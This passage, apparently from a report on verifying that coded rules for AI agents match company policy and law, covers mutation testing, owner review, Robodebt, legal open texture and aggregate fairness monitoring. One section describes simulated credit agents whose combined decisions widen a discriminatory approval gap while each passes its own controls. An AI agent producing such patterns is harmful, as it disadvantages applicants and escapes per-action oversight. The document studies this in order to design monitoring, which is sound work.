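Replay can also miss rare actions. One of the 40 combinations of rule and tool in the airline and retail policies had no calls in successful runs, so replay couldn't assess it. As with the medical-records runs, replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

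### Breaking the rule on purpose

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. An engineer makes one small change to a correct rule and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that kind of mistake.

Suppose the bank has four tests for its original payment rule, before the exemption for small payments:

- £40,000 to a confirmed payee, with approval from ops-22, should return "allow";
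- the same payment with the approver recorded as `null` should return "escalate";
- a payment to an unconfirmed payee should return "deny";
- a payment of £60,000 should return "deny".

These look reasonable, but they miss half of the following changes:

| Change to the rule | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|
| Remove the confirmed-payee check | Yes |
| Remove the £50,000 limit | Yes |
| Remove the approvers' list | Yes, because `null` now counts as a second person |
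| Remove the currency check | No |
| Change "no more than £50,000" to "less than £50,000" | No |
| Let the requester approve the payment | No |

The bank can add a test for each change that the other tests missed: a payment in Kuwaiti dinars, a payment of exactly £50,000, and one that ops-14 both requests and approves. The same method works on properties. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule, the solver's counterexample also confirmed that their ceiling was strict enough to detect the deletion.

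But mutation testing starts from the rule as written, so if the rule and its tests both misrepresent the policy, the tests may catch every change and still confirm the wrong behaviour. It also can't reveal a missing rule, because there is no code to change.

### Having two teams encode the same text

A bank can have two teams, perhaps operations and compliance, separately write rules for the same policy. If both teams use the same data fields, a solver can search for requests on which the two versions disagree. For example, one team might treat an account as confirmed only if staff have phoned the customer, while the other accepts any account the bank has paid before. The solver would return a payment to an account that the bank has paid before but never confirmed by phone, and the policy's owner could decide which rule was intended.

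Close agreement between two sets of rules is weaker evidence than it seems that either matches the policy. Yu and colleagues compared their compiled rules with a separate handwritten set, which refused all 228 of the airline calls that the compiled rules refused and 153 of the 159 retail calls. Yet both airline sets wrongly blocked cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets. The mistake emerged when a language model checked individual refusals against the full policy and conversation. At least four refusals were wrong, and in one of them the model misread the policy sentence in the same way as both sets of rules.

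Disagreements can be more useful. Yu and colleagues asked a model to judge 160 calls using only the clauses that the handwritten rules covered. It disagreed with those rules on 77:

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The policy could be read in more than one way | 43 |
| The handwritten rules had a gap | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The 43 cases mostly concerned whether one "yes" can cover several changes, and whether the agent must list the details first. The policy's owner has to choose between the readings, because neither is a coding error. After Yu and colleagues added two handwritten rules to address the gaps, the measured violation rate for retail under NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, which means the incomplete rules had understated it by about half.

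### Putting borderline cases to the policy's owner

The owner of a policy may find it hard to review a page of Cedar but easy to decide about a particular payment. These cases test the corrected payment rule, assuming each payment meets all its other conditions:

| Payment | What the rule does | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly £50,000 | Allows it | Whether "up to" includes the limit |
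| Euros worth £30,000 | Denies it | Whether the policy should cover other currencies |
| The approver reports to the requester | Allows it | Whether a junior colleague is independent enough |
| Staff confirmed the account three years ago | Allows it | Whether a confirmation should expire |

The last two cases expose conditions missing from both the manual and the code, so comparing the two would never reveal them. The owner should answer before seeing what the rule does, because people tend to accept a computer's answer.

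Small questions can also settle what a sentence means. In the album example, "The producer may also download any track" could mean that the producer may download tracks without being in the band, or that only a band member who is the producer may do so. The word "also" favours the first reading, but Vatsa and colleagues' system records the choice explicitly so that a reviewer can approve it.

This method can find only problems that someone has written a case for. The answers may also depend on who gives them. In Pochampally's benchmark, three students agreed on what an agent should do in only about half the scenarios. A bank could ask two responsible people to answer separately and then discuss the cases where they disagree.

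### When every check repeats the same misreading

Checks can fail together if they all depend on one interpretation. Suppose a model reads "a second member of staff" as "someone other than the agent", then writes the rule, the contract and the tests:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests by the same model | Pass, including one that expects ops-14 to be able to approve its own request |
| Proof against the model's contract | Succeeds, because both compare the approver with the agent |
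| Mutation testing | Finds no gap, because a test fails if the engineer removes the comparison |
| Replay of released payments | Finds no wrongly refused payments |
| A case in which ops-14 approves its own request | Exposes the mistake when the owner answers "deny" or "escalate" |

Translating the rule back into English may not help either. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method that translates a sentence into logic, back into a sentence, and into logic again, then uses software to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The paper treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) similarly cautions that a successful round trip isn't always reliable evidence of a correct original translation. Here, the rule might come back as "someone other than the sender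 must approve". That sounds right to a reader who assumes the sender is an employee, and it would translate into the same wrong comparison.

Using a different model for the tests should catch some random errors, but it helps less when the policy sentence is misleading. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" misled the compiler's model, the people who wrote the rules by hand and, on one call, the reviewing model. The bank therefore needs at least one check based on information beyond the policy's wording, such as payments that staff rejected, reports of past fraud, or the owner's explanation of why the rule exists.

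### Intent that forms case by case

All these methods assume that there is an intention for the rules to match. A sceptic could reply that people often haven't formed one. When the bank wrote its manual, perhaps nobody considered a payee that changes its company name after staff have confirmed the account. There would then be no answer to what the author "really meant" about that payment, and a rule that allows it would be neither faithful nor unfaithful to the policy.

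Some evidence supports this view, but it is easy to overstate. In Zheng and colleagues' study of instructions for coding agents, most of the policies that software could observe depended on context, but the missing context was usually a fact about the project, so the policy had an answer that its author hadn't written down. Only 9.4% of the observable policies depended on the current task. The airline's confirmation rule is closer to the sceptic's point, because its wording leaves unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes.

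The practical reply is to escalate cases that the policy doesn't cover and add each ruling to the policy. Vatsa and colleagues' floors and ceilings suggest one way to do this. Their system may either allow or deny a request that falls between the two limits, but a bank could send it to a person instead:

```
allow      if the request is inside the floor
deny       if the request is outside the ceiling
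escalate   otherwise
```

The floor might contain payments to accounts that staff have confirmed within the past year and whose details haven't changed since. The ceiling might contain payments to any confirmed account. A payment to the renamed company would fall between them.

An approver can decide whether to release that payment, but the policy's owner should decide how to handle similar payments in future, because an approver with 80 requests in the queue is badly placed to make policy. The owner's decision can become both a rule and a test, and comparing the old and new versions of the policy can confirm that the edit changed nothing else.

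Vatsa and colleagues' system keeps a log that links each sentence to the conditions and rules that came from it. If a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of that album, the system reopens that sentence and keeps the other approvals. It then checks the whole new policy.

This reply works only if the engine treats the new case as one the policy doesn't cover. Under the bank's original rule, a payee whose name has changed is still on the confirmed list, so the engine would allow the payment and nobody would learn of the gap in the policy. The bank therefore has to start with narrow permissions and accept more escalations until the owner has decided the common cases.

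Some rulings should not be turned into rules. If the owner releases a payment because they know the customer personally, that decision should remain a single approval because the engine has no data field for the owner's reason.

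## Checking that rules match the law

Although the owner of a company policy can settle what it means, nobody at a bank can do that for the law. The bank's lawyers can give an opinion and its supervisor can publish guidance, but courts have the last word, often years after the bank has acted. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that judges interpret only the provisions that come up in a dispute. Most legal text therefore has no authoritative reading to check a coded rule against. Software testers call the lack of a known correct answer the oracle problem, and *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as an important obstacle to testing tax software.

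### Open texture

Many legal terms also have no exact boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in 1961. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's toy car. *Metis AI* (2026) quotes Hart's description of such concepts as having a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt." *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that Hart thought judges needed some discretion because even careful drafters can't specify in advance what to do in every future situation.

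Legislators may also want a term to stay vague. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" are deliberately hard to formalise, to leave room for context and changing social norms. What counts as "foreseeable harm" under the Consumer Duty can similarly change. Once a new kind of fraud becomes well known, harm from it becomes foreseeable, so a bank's coded rule can fall out of date even if the Duty's wording stays the same.

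*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from Germany, where hospitals need a minimum number of cases to perform certain procedures. Whether a hospital is entitled to perform them depends partly on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Among sites below the minimum, the share that remained entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions. Differences in the hospitals involved may explain some of that rise, but a program with one fixed definition of "substantial" would probably have been wrong in at least some years.

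Experts can disagree even about fairly detailed provisions. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. A bank that asks two teams to encode a statute should therefore have them agree on the key terms first, or they will disagree too often for the bank to learn much from the differences.

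### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a famous early attempt to code a statute, the 1981 Act on British citizenship. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into Prolog in two months, without expert legal help. In Prolog, a programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows.

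The program leaves vague terms such as "good character" undefined. It assumes that they apply and includes them as conditions in its answer, which might be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Similarly, a policy engine could escalate a payment with a question attached, such as whether the customer's explanation is believable.

Missing facts caused more trouble. Under the Act, a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that translates the rule directly can't prove that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and refuses the citizenship the Act is meant to grant. Sergot and colleagues rewrote the rule so that the program must identify both parents before it can conclude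 that neither qualifies.

A bank's default-deny rule can conflict with the law. In Britain, a bank that refuses to refund a disputed payment generally has to prove that the customer authorised it or was at fault. An agent that refuses refunds whenever proof is missing would put that burden on the customer.

The abandoned baby was a useful test because the right answer was obvious. Sergot and colleagues had no general way to find such errors, and they repeatedly had to revise earlier rules when they reached later sections of the Act. They compared coded law to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A mathematician can prove what follows from axioms, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". The exercise also exposed an apparent gap in the Act, which has no provision for a baby whose parents later turn out not to qualify.

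### Catala: lawyers and programmers together

Statutes usually state a general rule first and list the exceptions later, sometimes many pages away. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around this pattern. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, with each piece of code next to the paragraph it implements. The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of one section of US tax law on home sales.

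Merigoux and colleagues also coded France's family benefits and compared their results with the government's online simulator. They found no differences, but the simulator left out children in the care of social services. They therefore read the source code of OpenFisca, the software behind the simulator, and found another mistake, an income cap applied to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. Comparing two programs' results can miss a difference like this if nobody thinks to test the case where it occurs.

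A small study tested whether lawyers could check the code by reading it. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students a program in which they had reversed one comparison, from "at most" to "at least". After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had noticed the error.

Merigoux and colleagues find this encouraging after a two-hour introduction. The students were also French and unfamiliar with US tax law. For a bank, the result is more of a warning, because five of the seven students were willing to certify code that contained a basic mistake. A bank would do better to ask its lawyers about borderline cases, as it would ask the owner of a company policy.

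### Robodebt: correct arithmetic, unlawful rule

Software can apply a rule exactly as designed and still break the law, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. A person's entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. If the person didn't provide other evidence, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

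Suppose someone had no work for half the year, received benefits, and then found a job:

```
actual:    13 fortnights × A$0 + 13 fortnights × A$2,000 = A$26,000
averaged:  A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight
```

This person correctly reported no earnings while receiving benefits. The software would infer A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate a debt.

In 2019, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The Federal Court later said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in such debts from roughly 433,000 people.

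The scheme's arithmetic was right, so tests written from its own specification would have passed, and a decision log would have shown consistent treatment. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, and that a tribunal had rejected averaging in individual cases from 2017. A bank needs a written legal basis for each rule before the rule takes effect, and a way to suspend the rule when a complaint or ruling casts doubt on that basis.

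### Checking against outside records

Past outcomes can be used to check a rule against answers that don't come from the person who wrote it. Bae coded South Korea's test for whether a company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, then compared the results with 10,901 annual disclosures by 1,677 listed companies.

The coded rule matched 89.1% of the disclosures. Agreement for 2015 to 2017 rose from 83–86% to 89–90% when Bae also coded a temporary provision that protected companies from a change in the law. A translator who read only the main text of the law would have missed that provision.

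The records also provided evidence about a disputed clause, which left it unclear whether companies that lost the temporary protection were entitled to a further three-year grace period. Bae read the clause as not giving them one, and this reading fitted 130 of the 189 disclosures on which the two readings gave different answers. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation, and doesn't treat the disclosures as settling the question, because the companies could have been wrong. Robodebt's records would similarly have supported averaging for years.

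Completed tax returns can serve as an answer key for testing tax software. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms into programs, then tested the programs on 51 returns that accountants had prepared separately. The program written by GPT-6 got all of them right, including the intermediate figures. Even if the returns were typical, this result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 5.7%. Han and colleagues also worked from forms and official instructions, which have less legal authority than the tax statutes. If the instructions misstate a statute, the program and an accountant who follows them could make the same mistake.

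### Turning AI policy documents into rules

Much of the text that banks now have to interpret is about AI itself. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, tested how well language models can convert such documents into structured rules. Their system works in five steps:

1. Software splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain a duty.
2. A model records each duty in a fixed format, with fields for whom it applies to, the hazard, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the source passage.
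3. A model checks the record for missing or conflicting parts and repairs it. A solver can also look for contradictions between rules.
4. Software merges duplicates.
5. A model marks whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test.

To measure the system's accuracy, two people independently extracted rules from a set of passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The two agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect), but less well on the hazard it addressed (0.64). The table compares the system's output with the reviewed human version, using two scores that run from 0 to 1.

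| Document | Rules extracted | Testable | Finding the right passages | Matching the rule's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST's AI risk framework | 117 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 77 | 86% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Datla and colleagues conclude that the rules closely match human work. That is fair for finding passages, but the scores for details are low. Missed passages may explain part of this, but in a separate test, a version that covered 94% of the passages still scored only 0.39 on details. Calling the rules "executable" is also generous, because the conditions, exceptions and requirements are still ordinary sentences that someone has to turn into Rego or another rule language before a policy engine can apply them.

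Merging duplicate rules can remove a legal distinction. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, a developer that uses sensitive personal data to detect bias must establish that other data wouldn't be enough, and must also record why. The system combined these two requirements into one rule. A developer could do the analysis and fail to record it, so an examiner would probably treat the two as separate duties.

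Datla and colleagues also gave an assistant three rules based on the health privacy text. Violations fell from 34% to 5% across 60 prompts, but a language model judged the answers against those same rules. The test therefore shows that the rules changed the assistant's behaviour, but it did not check whether they state the law correctly.

Datla and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous wording, cross-references and nested exceptions cause errors. Their format can't express some conditions about time or probability, and the system sometimes drops qualifiers or fails to distinguish between "may", "should" and "shall". They consider human oversight essential when the stakes are high.

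### Duties that apply to all the decisions together

Even perfect rules for individual actions can miss duties that depend on the overall pattern of a bank's decisions. In Britain, for example, a lender can be liable for indirect discrimination if a practice it can't justify puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe how credit agents could produce such a pattern even though each agent passes its own controls.

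Their example concerns applicants with a "thin file", meaning little borrowing history. This isn't a protected characteristic, but it is common among recent immigrants. A cautious lender lowers an applicant's score when it can't estimate their creditworthiness precisely:

```
adjusted score = estimated score − caution × uncertainty
```

Suppose a bank has ten applicants with long credit histories and ten with thin files, and each group has estimated scores of 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100. The uncertainty is 5 points for a long history and 15 for a thin file. The bank's agents approve anyone with an adjusted score of at least 70, and the policy engine checks that applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision.

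| Caution | Long history approved | Thin file approved | Gap | Violations the engine finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20 points | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 40 points | 0 |

A more detailed check on each decision wouldn't solve this. Suppose the bank limits the gap between the two approval rates to five points, and an agent refuses a thin-file applicant with an estimated score of 80. The refusal is consistent with the limit in a month when the rates are equal, but contributes to a breach in a month when they are 40 points apart. An engine that receives only the facts of that application must give the same answer in both months.

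Checking each agent's approval rates separately isn't enough either. Suppose an application passes through four agents, which check identity, income, affordability and fraud. Each agent passes 95% of the applicants with long histories who reach it and 90% of those with thin files, so each agent is within the five-point limit. But 81% of the first group pass all four (0.95⁴), compared with 66% of the second (0.90⁴), a gap of about 16 points.

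De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit agents that adjusted their caution in response to shared losses. The approval gap grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no agent violated its own controls. When software monitored the combined gap and reduced the authority of the agents contributing most to it, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. The simulated agents were simple formulas, and the monitor had direct access to the gap, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect at a real bank.

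A bank could calculate the gap from its decision log, but it would need to know each applicant's group and have enough decisions to compare. When approval rates are near 50%, each group needs nearly 800 applicants before a measured gap of five percentage points is unlikely to be chance. If the engine finds a gap, it should alert the people responsible for lending and pause the agents during the investigation. Closing the gap by approving the next few applicants from the disadvantaged group would be riskier, because treating people differently based on their group could itself be unlawful.

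### What to encode when the duty is a standard

One option is to encode only duties that name an action, such as approving a transfer, and leave standards such as fairness to people who can consider the circumstances. This keeps the engine's decisions predictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code. Software can still help people apply the standards. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests checking the structure of a legal argument, for example whether it addresses every required factor. A bank could require an approver to answer a question about the customer's vulnerability before releasing a payment.

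The main difficulty is that a standard also applies to actions that no rule escalates. If the engine lets an agent clear a payment backlog alone, the Consumer Duty still applies to the retail customers' payments in it, but nobody considers the duty. Escalating every payment would overload the approvers.

A bank could instead set a limit stricter than the law probably requires, so that it doesn't need to find the exact legal boundary. Bae's results give some support to this approach. When a company's revenue was within 20% of the legal ceiling, the coded rule matched the company's disclosure only 76.8% of the time, compared with about 91% further from the ceiling.

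A strict margin works only if one direction is clearly safer. Holding a suspicious payment may prevent fraud, but it may also make a customer lose a house purchase, which is also a foreseeable harm. In the lending example, doubling the agents' caution doubled the approval gap, so a margin that seemed prudent to the credit team would have increased the risk of discrimination. Strict margins suit one-sided limits, such as the amount an agent may release alone, especially if payments above the limit go to a person instead of being refused.

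Regulators could also publish rules in machine-readable form. Many firms now translate the same legal text into code separately, and each can make its own mistakes. A regulator could settle an unclear term once, correct errors for everyone and issue a new version when the law changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes pairing legal provisions with code that software can evaluate each time an agent acts. The written provision would keep its ordinary legal meaning, and the code would have only the authority that legislation gave it.

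That limit on the code's authority creates the main problem. A court could reject the code's reading after hundreds of firms have relied on it if the code is only guidance, but making it binding would turn any programming error into law. Either way, firms would all make the same mistake at once. The regulator would also have to set an exact threshold for standards such as foreseeable harm, which legislators deliberately left without one.

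A more modest step would be for regulators to publish test cases. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice already describe situations in prose. If regulators added structured facts and an expected outcome to each, a bank could run the cases through its own rules, whatever programming language the rules were written in. New court decisions could become new cases. The cases wouldn't cover every situation, but they would come from someone other than the author of the bank's rules.

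For now, banks can start with the duties that name a specific action, add strict margins where it is clear which direction is safer, and have people review both individual escalations and overall patterns.

### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can't establish how a future court will interpret a rule. They can follow a trace from the legal clause to the rule, its tests and the decision log. The trace should also record the bank's reading of the clause, because that is where a legal mistake is most likely to enter. If the invented bank were in Bangkok, its trace might look like this:

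| Part of the trace | Example | What the auditor can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Human participation or oversight in approving transfers | The bank used the current text | How far the policy binds the bank |
| Reading | A named person must release each held payment | Who chose this reading, when and why | Whether the Bank of Thailand would agree |
| Rule | Escalate `release_payment` unless an authorised person has approved it | The live rule matches the reading | Whether another tool can also move money |
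| Test | A release without approval returns "escalate" | The test passes on the live version | Cases nobody tested |
| Log | ops-22 approved payment HP-2291 | The approval came before the release | How carefully ops-22 checked it |

Kang similarly mapped GAIE, the framework for AI-written code, to the Bank of Thailand's policy. The map links GAIE to all 17 requirements that Kang considers applicable, but Kang cautions that "traceability does not equal compliance".

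The auditor should follow the trace in both directions, as with company policy. Under Robodebt, an auditor who started from the rule could have asked which provision allowed officials to treat average earnings as actual fortnightly earnings. A complete trace can still include a misreading of a real clause, so it is evidence of diligence but not of legal correctness.

If a court later rejects the bank's reading of the law, the bank can also use the trace to find every rule that depends on that reading, search the log for decisions made under those rules, and work out which customers it needs to compensate.
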